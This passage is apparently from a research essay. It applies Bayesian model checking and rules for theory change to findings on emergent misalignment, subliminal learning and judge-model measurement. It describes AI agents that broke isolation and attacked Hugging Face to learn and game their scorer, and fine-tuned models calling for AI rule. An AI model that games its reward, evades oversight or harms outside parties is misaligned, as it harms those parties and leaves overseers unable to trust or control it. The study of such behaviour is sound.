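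Passing a check is good evidence against an error only if the check would probably have caught it. Suppose researchers decide to reject a hypothesized rate of 0.2 if they see 8 or more successes in 20 trials. They will reject it about 87% of the time if the true rate is 0.5, but only about 10% of the time if the true rate is 0.25. A pass therefore makes 0.5 unlikely but is almost no evidence against 0.25. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test's ability to catch a given error its severity.

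### Checking as a separate step

Box (1982) concluded that researchers alternate between two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. He thought Bayesian methods completely solved the problem of estimation and could help compare models. But these methods always take the models being compared as given, so he thought they couldn't do the most essential part of criticism.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) distinguish the scientist from an imaginary "Bayesian agent", which is certain that one of its theories is exactly true and learns only by Bayes' rule. By a classic theorem, such an agent's beliefs will converge on the truth if the truth is on its list and the data are informative enough. An agent whose list lacks the truth still expects to converge, and gives zero probability to data that would show otherwise. On this view, scientists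 can use the agent's calculations without sharing its certainty, but they have to check its work themselves.

One of their examples comes from research on income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his collaborators began with a model in which richer voters were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election the improved model failed too, and they expanded it again.

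Gelman and Shalizi think the purpose of checking a model is to find out how it fails and whether the failure matters, not to prove it false. In social science, they say, every model in use is false, and enough data will reject any of them. For example, suppose a theory predicts misaligned answers 0.1% of the time and the true rate is 0.12%. A million answers would probably contain about 1,200 misaligned ones. Under the theory, the chance of seeing that many or more would be less than one in a billion, even though the theory is nearly right. A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, so researchers should report the size of the error as well.

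The case for a separate step is convincing. In the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the odds of 315 to 1 are correct but don't reveal the problem, which a quick comparison with the data does. The account works less well for theories stated in words. W doesn't predict any particular rate until somebody translates it into numbers, so a failed check may reflect a bad translation rather than a flaw in W.

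### Does a test need an alternative?

Many Bayesians object to rejecting a theory when there is nothing to replace it. Gelman and Shalizi quote a version of this objection from a 1995 textbook by Mark Schervish. If a list contains every theory a person is willing to consider, rejecting the list would mean giving up on probability models altogether. Otherwise, the person should add the other theories to the list and update.

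Gelman and Shalizi reply that this advice doesn't help, because nobody can list every theory that might be correct. They also point out that scientists often recognize that a theory has failed before they have a replacement. At the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew from Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, though they didn't yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

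Gelman, Meng and Stern describe a smaller case, a model of a brain scan that predicted how many gamma rays would arrive in each of 22,464 bins. They measured the misfit by squaring the difference between the observed and predicted counts in each bin, dividing by the predicted count, and adding up the results. If the model were right, the total should not have exceeded about 23,000, but it was about 30,000. They rejected the model without having another model to replace it, but they couldn't tell from the total what was wrong. The description of the equipment might have been inaccurate, the counts might have varied more than the model allowed, or the division of the image into pixels might have introduced errors.

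The objection still has some force, because a p-value calculated without an alternative can exaggerate the evidence against a hypothesis, and Gelman and Shalizi themselves acknowledge that p-values can do so drastically. The constant rate that best fits 10 successes in 20 trials is 0.5, and it makes that exact result only 87 times as probable as 0.2 does, although a p-value of 0.0026 sounds like odds of almost 400 to 1 against 0.2. If 0.5 had started out a thousand times less probable than 0.2, then 0.2 would still be more than 11 times as probable after the result. A failed check is a good reason to look for another theory, but how much less we should believe the old one depends partly on what alternatives we find.

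### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same data to update the theories and to test them, which can make it too lenient, as critics say. Suppose the only theory on the list is that the process has some constant success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. After 10 successes in 20 trials, the updated theory predicts a count near 10, and the check gives a p-value of 0.56. The theory would have passed with any other count too, because updating fits the rate to the observed count.

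In *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman replies that this isn't a problem, because it means only that the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. The remedy is to test a different aspect. *All Models Are False* quotes the statistician David Cox's suggestion that researchers use part of the information in the data to estimate unknown quantities and the rest to criticize the model.

We can use the number of successes to estimate the rate, and their order to test the theory that the rate is constant and the trials are independent. Under that theory, all 184,756 possible orders of 10 successes and 10 failures are equally probable, and only two of them put all the successes together at one end. Seeing one of those two would be strong evidence against the theory, even though it fits the number of successes perfectly.

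Researchers can also use one set of data to update their confidence in the listed theories and another to test those theories. This is easy for anyone who can sample more answers from a language model, but new answers from the same model share any peculiarities that come from its training.

### Choosing the test afterwards

A more serious worry is that people choose the test statistic after seeing the result. Every large data set is unusual in some way, and a researcher who looks long enough will find it. If a true theory has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

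The best protection against exaggerating a theory's failure is to choose the statistic before collecting the data. For emergent misalignment, a check would exaggerate the failure if it used only the eight questions the team had selected and left out the ones it had fixed in advance.

Researchers can't choose a statistic in advance for behavior they haven't imagined, and that behavior is the most likely to call for a new theory. They can instead write down the statistic that the first observation suggests, then apply it to a new experiment. They can also roughly correct for choosing the statistic after seeing the data by multiplying the p-value by the number of statistics they might have used. With 20 candidates, a p-value of 0.0026 becomes 0.052, which is no longer strong evidence. The number of candidates is a guess, so this correction works best when the p-value is so small that any reasonable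 guess leads to the same conclusion.

### What a single training run can show

Suppose a theory predicts that models fine-tuned on a certain data set will give misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Researchers fine-tune one model, sample 100 answers, and find 5 misaligned ones. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of 5 or more is about 7 in 100 million. Multiplying that by 1,000 to allow for a thousand possible test statistics still gives only about 7 in 100,000.

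If the judge model is sound and the answers are independent, the researchers can safely conclude that this model's rate on these questions is higher than 0.1%. But this doesn't mean the theory of training has only a 7 in 100 million chance of being right. The theory is about what fine-tuning generally does, and they have fine-tuned only once.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Suppose that, in a less rigid version of the theory, 1 run in 50 produces a model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time, while the other runs produce models with a rate of 0.1%. The chance of 5 or more misaligned answers in 100 is then about 0.02 × 0.56, or 1.1%. This is about 160,000 times higher than under the original version, and the only change is an assumption about how runs vary. The researchers can't test that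 assumption because they have only one observation of the variation.

Sampling more answers won't show whether the researchers have an ordinary run or the one in 50. If 500 out of 10,000 answers are misaligned, they know this model's rate to within about half a percentage point, but the less rigid theory still gives such a run a chance of about 2%.

Gelman, Meng and Stern explain that a check depends on what counts as repeating the experiment. In the standard posterior predictive check, the unknown quantity that produced the data stays the same in every repetition, which here means sampling again from the same trained model. They also describe a mixed version, which draws a new value of the unknown quantity for each simulated data set. Here that corresponds to training a new model each time. Testing a theory of training requires the mixed version.

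Such variation may matter. The replication attempt found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, which suggests that outcomes can differ a lot, though it compared different models rather than repeated runs of the same one.

Suppose the researchers repeat the fine-tuning until they have six models, and three of them give misaligned answers about 5% of the time. If only 1 run in 50 produces a misaligned model, as the less rigid theory predicts, the chance of three or more in six is about 1.5 in 10,000, so that theory fails too. Collecting 100 answers from each model would be enough to show this, and those 600 answers would test a theory of training better than 10,000 from one run.

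Repeated runs can't reveal an error that affects all of them equally. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as misaligned, every run will fail the check, whatever the fine-tuning did.

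## Surprises that need no new theory

A faulty judge model can make every theory on a list fail its check, so their failure doesn't prove that a theory is missing from the list. The surprising result may be an artefact of the experiment's set-up rather than an effect of the fine-tuning. It may follow from an accepted theory in a way that nobody had worked out. Or one of the listed theories may have predicted it, and people were surprised because they had given that theory too little weight. The first case calls for a better experiment and the second for a better derivation. In the third, researchers only need to use Bayes' rule to update the weight they give the theory.

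### Duhem's problem

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem observed that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

Theory L (fine-tuning changes only what the data cover) predicts that a model fine-tuned on insecure code will answer an unrelated question as it did before, but only if we also assume that the judge scores answers correctly, that the question is unrelated to the training data, and that fine-tuning hasn't broken the model. A hostile answer shows only that Theory L or at least one of these assumptions is false.

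Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses two proposed planets to illustrate the problem. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently kept the theory and rejected the assumption that all the planets were known. Observers found Neptune the following year. Le Verrier then explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was equally good both times, but only Neptune passed a separate test. Someone who blames a surprising result on the judge model should likewise test the judge separately.

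### Dividing the blame

Jon Dorling in 1979 and Michael Strevens in 2001 used Bayes' rule to divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. Call the theory T and the assumptions A. In Strevens's simplest case, the result E is impossible if T and A are both true and certain otherwise. The theory's new probability is then

P(T | E) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

The table gives two invented cases, in which T and A are independent before the result.

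| | T before | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted theory, doubtful experiment | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Doubtful theory, trusted experiment | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

When a prediction fails, most of the blame falls on whichever was less certain to begin with, the theory or the auxiliary assumptions. Gershman stresses that a person who keeps a well-supported theory and blames the experiment isn't necessarily biased, because this can follow from Bayes' rule. In principle, the rule applies in the same way to theories and auxiliary assumptions, and to good and bad excuses. An "ad hoc" excuse is a hypothesis with a low prior and a high likelihood.

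Strevens's formula gives too much weight to failed assumptions as an explanation for emergent misalignment, because it treats the observed result, E, as certain whenever an assumption fails. An experiment can go wrong in many ways, and few of them would make a model call for AI rule. We therefore also need to estimate the probability of E given that the experiment went wrong.

### An invented case

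Suppose researchers assign a probability of 0.3 to their experiment being faulty, and a faulty experiment has a 0.05 chance of producing the call for AI rule. The remaining 0.7 goes to L and theory W (fine-tuning also weakens refusals), which together gave the result a probability of 0.0105. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance of the result gives 0.015 and 0.00735, so the probability that the experiment is faulty rises to 0.67.

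A second team then repeats the experiment with its own code, questions and judge. If the first result was an artefact, the second team has a 0.05 chance of getting the same result through an unrelated mistake. If the effect is real, the team has a 0.8 chance of getting that result.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the first result | After the first result | Chance of replication | After replication |
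|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Real effect (L or W) | 0.7 | 0.0105 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

One replication is enough to make the artefact unlikely. The figure of 0.8 assumes that L and W gave the first result a low probability because researchers didn't know whether fine-tuning has such effects at all. Once it has had one, a repeat is likely. (This differs from the earlier assumption that two teams' results are independent under each theory.)

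The replication must also be independent. If the second team uses the first team's judge and questions, it will probably repeat any mistakes in them. If an artefact has a 0.6 chance of replicating, a successful replication lowers the probability that the result is an artefact only from 0.67 to 0.60.

W has a probability of about 0.84 after a successful replication, even though it predicted the original result badly. Replication shows whether there is an effect to explain, but not whether any listed theory explains it.

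### Replications of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is almost certainly real, but researchers have not measured its size well. The best evidence that it is real comes from teams that changed the models, the data and the judge all at once. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports. Each answer came from one of four tasks, which were giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing. The misalignment spread to other topics and tasks, but more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic, so a model that had learned to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance. A Gemini model scored the answers, and the team checked its scores against human labels and a second judge.

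Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets. Misbehavior increased in seven of the models, by very different amounts. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior.

The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed. It may be resistant to emergent misalignment, but it also has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network untouched. Duhem's problem therefore arises for failed replications too. The same caution applies to the attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 models.

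The reader who compared the insecure-code model's 5.7% with a jailbroken model's 5.2% also doubts that the first experiments demonstrated emergent misalignment. He points out that an open Qwen model reached only about 4 to 6%, and that later teams got much higher rates from training data that, like the test questions, consisted of plain-English requests for advice.

His comparison doesn't suggest an artefact, however. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers, so the 5.7% rate still needs an explanation. If training on insecure code did no more than jailbreak the model, W would be a natural explanation, and no new theory would be necessary. But the insecure-code model mostly kept its refusals, which W doesn't predict.

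### Which answers count as misaligned?

Measurement problems are a more serious criticism. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, such as customer-service conversations and fantasy stories, and found misaligned answers by the usual method. When they read the answers, they saw that the model trained on fiction had answered serious questions with rambling stories, and that models trained to produce database queries or structured data had given those to people asking for help. One answer about electrical outlets was dangerously wrong, apparently because the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

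Hao and Andrews argue that such answers are not emergent misalignment, a term that should mean a shift toward a generally misaligned character. They described the fine-tuning data to the judge and told it to look for that shift. The measured rates of emergent misalignment then dropped, leaving only traces in the finance and fiction models.

Jan Betley, the original paper's lead author, replied that he had revised the original judge's instructions many times, including adding a separate label for irrelevant code, and had checked by hand that they worked for GPT-4o. He added that researchers can show the effect exists by looking for clearly hostile answers, and that it then matters little whether the reported rate is 5% or 15%. But to claim that one model is more affected than another, they have to make sure that stray code or fiction isn't causing the difference. His reply defends the original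 discovery well, but it does little to support later papers that compare rates.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misalignment rates depend on scoring. For a fixed set of answers, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending only on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. For another model, the rate was 26.87% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers scored exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score gave 32.71% under either rule.

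Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on odd but harmless data. Unpopular aesthetic preferences led to misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers, and factual answers with a scatological theme led to 4.52%. An earlier study had found only 4.01% after fine-tuning on deliberately misaligned code. Perhaps any unusual training data disturbs a model slightly, even when it is harmless. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's misalignment, because the security-class control was trained on the same strange code and showed little misalignment.

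Judges can also be accurate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a related effect, in which harmful examples in a prompt make a model misbehave without any fine-tuning. Human raters labeled 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge flagged 85.1% of the answers the raters called misaligned and passed 98.9% of the rest.

These error rates matter most when misalignment is rare. If 5% of a model's answers were misaligned, the judge would flag 5.3% of all answers, and about a fifth of those flagged would be harmless. If only 0.1% were misaligned, it would flag 1.2%, and more than nine in ten of those would be harmless. Errors at these rates could not have produced the difference between 20% for insecure code and roughly zero for secure code, but they could account for a rate of 1 or 2%.

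### An artefact in the recovery

A real effect can have features that are artefacts. One candidate is how easily a few good examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to have recovered. Its misalignment fell sharply after just 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back.

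The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The apparently rapid recovery, which had seemed to be about values, depended heavily on this difference. When they made the lengths similar, the recovery largely vanished, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

Rao and colleagues say this doesn't mean emergent misalignment is absent, and they reproduced it themselves. They used one base model, and Askin and colleagues found that good data for almost any task brought misalignment close to zero in their own models. The narrower lesson is that a theory designed to explain why recovery takes only 40 examples might have been explaining an effect of answer length. The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reformatting the prompts without changing their content reduced emergent misalignment by an average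 of 52.5%.

### What a single rate leaves out

Instead of relying on a single misalignment rate, Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They express each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's deception rate goes from 50% to 60%, the change is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2.

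The usual eight questions measure the overall size of the change well. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the rates on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change. But they are a poor guide to what changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehavior. The largest differences were most often in deception.

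A rate of zero can mislead as well. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the usual questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18. So a researcher who relies on the single rate can miss a surprise or treat two different surprises as one.

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), so their error bars don't include variation between training runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds. It finds the same overall pattern before and after fine-tuning when the threshold for misalignment moves from 50 to 90, although the rates change.

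Running only one random seed can make a method look helpful when other seeds would show a net loss, as a result from outside this field illustrates. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines a method in which a model trains on the majority vote of its own answers. On a set of 175 problems, the model learned to solve 20 and lost the ability to solve 11 with the first seed. On the same problems, it gained 19 and lost 29 with a second seed, and gained 18 and lost 24 with a third.

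### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed at least as strange as emergent misalignment. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on what was left. The student also came to prefer owls. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, through numbers, code and written reasoning.

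*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version using networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each network has some extra outputs that play no part in the task. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and the student then learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or a label, yet it picks up some of the teacher's ability.

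Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. It requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and otherwise uses only ordinary facts about gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes a network's weights by a small step in the direction that most reduces its errors.

The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turns the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step toward those outputs, reducing the squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

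Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it in the opposite direction from the teacher. If the teacher's change has any effect on the copied outputs, the student moves partly the same way. If the teacher got its trait from a small step of gradient descent, this movement strengthens the trait in the student too. The proof doesn't depend on what the outputs mean.

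A toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and the number it writes is 2*a* − *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its number also rises from 0 to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then trains on that number. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.02 and *b* falls by 0.01. The student's number rises to 0.05, as intended, but its liking for owls also rises, from 0 to 0.01.

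A different student might write the number *a* − 2*b*. One step toward the same target raises *a* by 0.01 and lowers *b* by 0.02, so its liking for owls falls to −0.01. It learns the number equally well, but the number relates to the trait differently in this network.

### Getting the likelihood wrong

Subliminal learning shows that a reasoner can have the right theory and still assign a result the wrong likelihood. Suppose someone assumed the standard account of gradient descent and gave transfer through numbers a probability of 0.001 before seeing the proof and 0.5 after. The Shannon surprise of the result would fall from about 10 bits to 1, although the experiment and the theory are the same.

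Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner already knows what each theory implies. A reasoner who doesn't can give a new theory too much credit. If a rival theory gave the transfer a probability of 0.4, its odds relative to the standard account would rise by a factor of 400 under the mistaken likelihood but fall slightly under the corrected one.

The theorem also counts against L. Read strictly, L implies that training on numbers can't affect a preference for owls. This conflicts with the standard account of gradient descent when a teacher and student share their starting weights, so people who believed both held inconsistent beliefs, which the experiment exposed. Some researchers similarly claim that emergent misalignment was predictable from models' internal representations.

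### The theorem explains only part of it

The proof covers one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that real training takes many steps and the guarantee can fail once the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the later steps in the digit experiment. The student's steps stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the trait throughout training, and this alignment helped cause the transfer. This is good evidence that the explanation extends beyond the first step, at least in small networks.

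Transfer between models with different starting weights is harder to explain. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found such transfer in the Pythia and OLMo families of language models. They counted the training runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the share of these runs, followed by the median increase in the animal's probability among them.

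| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Same weights before pretraining, different data | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Different weights before pretraining, same data | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

("Different data" means a different order of the same data for Pythia and a different body of text for OLMo.)

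Only the first row meets the theorem's condition exactly, because pretraining on different data gives even identical networks different weights. Transfer is much stronger in that row, as one would expect from the theorem. The weaker transfer in the other rows needs another explanation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees transfer under certain conditions without ruling it out elsewhere.

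Part of that explanation may be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which numbers appeared just as often but in no meaningful order. When teacher and student were the same model, this preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that produces the teacher's bias. The theorem removed much of the surprise, but the paper acknowledges that it is still a mystery why some traits transfer and others don't.

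### A theory with too little weight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that some of the problems were impossible, and that the agents wanted the scorer to accept answers they had reached by cheating.

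This event was shocking, but the idea behind it was old. Reward was already on Kokotajlo's list of possible goals, and the three forecasts for it (50%, 5% and 20%) can serve as priors in a simplified example. According to the reward theory, training on automatically scored tasks makes a model care about its score. Suppose the probability that agents would go this far to learn how the scorer works is 0.3 under this theory and 0.01 under the others taken together.

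| Prior for the reward theory | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |

Even the most skeptical forecaster now thinks the reward theory is more likely than not, and this required no new theory. The skeptic would have given the event a probability of about 0.025 beforehand, and would now give a similar event about 0.19. When the list contains only L and W, updating raises the probability of another call for AI rule from 0.0105 to just 0.019. Reweighting can make a result unsurprising only if some theory on the list predicts it reasonably well.

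People who knew the field well still reacted differently. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) considered the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. One of the investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They could both be right, because a person can expect a kind of behavior and still be surprised by how soon it arrives or by its scale.

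Some details also fit the reward theory less well than the headline does. Mother Jones describes agents that seemed to sacrifice themselves for the group, including one that was apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail individually. A model that pursues only its own score shouldn't do this. A model that pursues the group's score might, and so might one that tries to complete a shared task by any means available. Each of these is a more specific version of a theory already on the list, but researchers would need to state them separately to tell which one the evidence favors.

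The finding about motive also depends on auxiliary assumptions. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company limited them to the week of the attack. They relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, and Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' stated reasoning. They also weren't confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied. If the agents' written reasoning is a poor guide to why they acted, the likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.01 should be closer together. With likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.05, the skeptic's 5% would rise only to about 10%.

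## Rules for when to stop reweighting and look for a new theory

Researchers who have ruled out a faulty experiment, a mistaken derivation and a theory given too little weight may still have a result that none of their theories predicted well. Philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have proposed several rules for when to stop reweighting those theories and look for a new one.

### Abduction

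In lectures he gave in 1903, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a form of reasoning he called abduction.

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If theory A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Abduction gives only a reason to test A, which is deliberately weaker than a reason to believe it. Evans reasoned this way when he suspected that fine-tuning had simply broken the model, and his team ran controls to find out.

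Abduction allows far too many theories. Suppose again that a model fine-tuned on insecure code outputs the unsolicited claim that AIs should rule humans. If a disgruntled employee had secretly trained the model to do this, the result would be a matter of course, but few groups would spend a month investigating that explanation. Researchers also have to ask how plausible a theory was before the result, much as Horwich's condition requires.

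Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas, but the hypothesis A already appears in the second step of his scheme, so somebody must have thought of it by then. A group that has no such hypothesis can use only the first step, in which a surprising fact prompts the search for one. The scheme doesn't specify how surprising the fact has to be.

### Ortoleva's threshold

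In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, the economist Pietro Ortoleva (2010) makes explicit what leads someone to question their model. He describes an investor who relies on one economic model until a financial crisis occurs. Her model allowed for a crisis but gave it a very low probability, so she wonders whether she had the wrong model all along.

In his account, a person has several possible priors in mind, each a complete set of beliefs, and a "prior over priors" that ranks them by plausibility. She also has a threshold between 0 and 1. She then proceeds as follows.

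1. She adopts the most plausible prior and ignores the rest.
2. When news arrives to which this prior gave a probability above the threshold, she updates it by Bayes' rule.
3. When the probability was at or below the threshold, she returns to the prior over priors and updates that by Bayes' rule.
4. She adopts whichever prior now ranks highest and updates it on the news.

This example uses a threshold of 0.05 and two priors. The L–W prior assigns probability 0.5 each to theory L (fine-tuning changes only what the data cover) and theory W (fine-tuning also weakens refusals). The character prior favors theories in which fine-tuning can change a model's whole character.

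| Prior | Weight before E | Probability of E | Product | Weight after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L–W prior | 0.9 | 0.0105 | 0.00945 | 0.32 |
| Character prior | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The L–W prior gave E a probability below 0.05, so Ortoleva's researcher reconsiders, selects the character prior and drops the L–W prior entirely. An ordinary Bayesian would do the same multiplication but keep both priors, with weights of 0.32 and 0.68. With a threshold of 0.01, the researcher would never have reconsidered, because 0.0105 is above it, and would have ended up 95% sure of W.

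Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a switch. If the character prior had given E a probability below 0.0945, its product would have been smaller than 0.00945, and she would have returned to the L–W prior.

The character prior also has to be on the list before the result comes in. Ortoleva calls the priors on the list "conceivable", meaning that the person could have used them all along. A group whose list contains only the L–W prior will cross the threshold and pick the same prior again. The rule therefore describes how people switch between sets of beliefs they already have, but not how they invent new ones.

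It also gives little guidance on where to put the threshold. Ortoleva set out to describe behavior, and he notes that behavior only narrows the threshold to a range. If someone follows Bayes' rule after news with a probability of 6% but not after news with a probability of 3%, any threshold from 3% up to 6% fits. Weinstein (2010) argues in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that Ortoleva's assumptions allow a threshold arbitrarily close to 1 and are so weak that a suitable choice of priors can reproduce almost any reaction to news.

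### Bayes-factor surprise

A different approach starts from the possibility that the world has changed. In *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a friend who walks to a coffee shop every day after work and arrives at about the same time. Then a new bridge opens that saves her a detour, and she starts arriving much earlier. Someone who averaged the new times with months of old ones would take far too long to notice the change.

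Their measure compares how well two beliefs predicted the new observation. One is the current belief, and the other is the original belief from before any data came in:

S = P(E under the original belief) / P(E under the current belief)

This ratio determines how much of the past to forget. If *p* is the probability that the world changes at any given step, and *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*), then

γ = *m*S / (1 + *m*S)

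new belief = (1 − γ) × (current belief, updated on E) + γ × (original belief, updated on E)

Suppose a researcher started undecided between L and W, and many uneventful experiments have made her 99% sure of L. The probability of E is 0.00119 under her current belief and 0.0105 under her original belief, so S is 8.8. If she puts the chance of a change at 10%, γ is about 0.49. Updating her current belief would raise the probability of W to only 0.17, while updating her original belief would raise it to 0.95. With the mixture, it rises to 0.56.

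Liakoni and colleagues proved that this mixture follows exactly from Bayes' rule when the world can change abruptly in this way. The value of γ depends on *p*, and with a 1% chance of change it would be only 0.08.

The way fine-tuning works presumably doesn't change suddenly, but developers change their architectures and training methods, so results from older models may stop applying. A partial reset is a sensible response.

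The reset doesn't help find a missing theory, because it returns the researcher to her original belief, which covered only L and W. If both theories give E a likelihood of 0.001, E is equally unlikely under the original and current beliefs, so S is 1, γ equals *p*, and she forgets no more than she would after an ordinary result.

### Latent-cause models

Latent-cause models treat each observation as the product of a hidden cause and don't fix the number of causes in advance, so they set aside some probability for a new one. For example, *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes* (Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2012) assumes that the number of causes is unbounded but that only finitely many affect the observations. The paper applies the method to a medical dataset.

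Many such models use a rule known as the Chinese restaurant process. Each new customer in an imaginary restaurant joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, and sometimes starts a new table. After *n* observations, of which cause *k* produced *n*ₖ, the probabilities for the next one are

P(old cause *k*) = *n*ₖ / (*n* + α)

P(new cause) = α / (*n* + α)

The number α sets how probable a new cause is. Psychologists use the rule to model how animals learn. In *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022), an animal attributes each trial to a hidden cause. Causes it hasn't encountered for a while become less probable, but their probability never drops to zero, because an old cause may become active again.

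Suppose a group has explained 20 earlier fine-tuning results by the mechanisms in L and W, and α is 1. The probability of a new cause is 1/21, or 0.048. The group then observes E, which has a likelihood of 0.05 under a new cause and 0.0105 under the old ones. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.0024 and 0.0100, so the probability of a new cause rises to 0.19.

| α | Earlier results | Probability of a new cause before E | After E |
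|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.048 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

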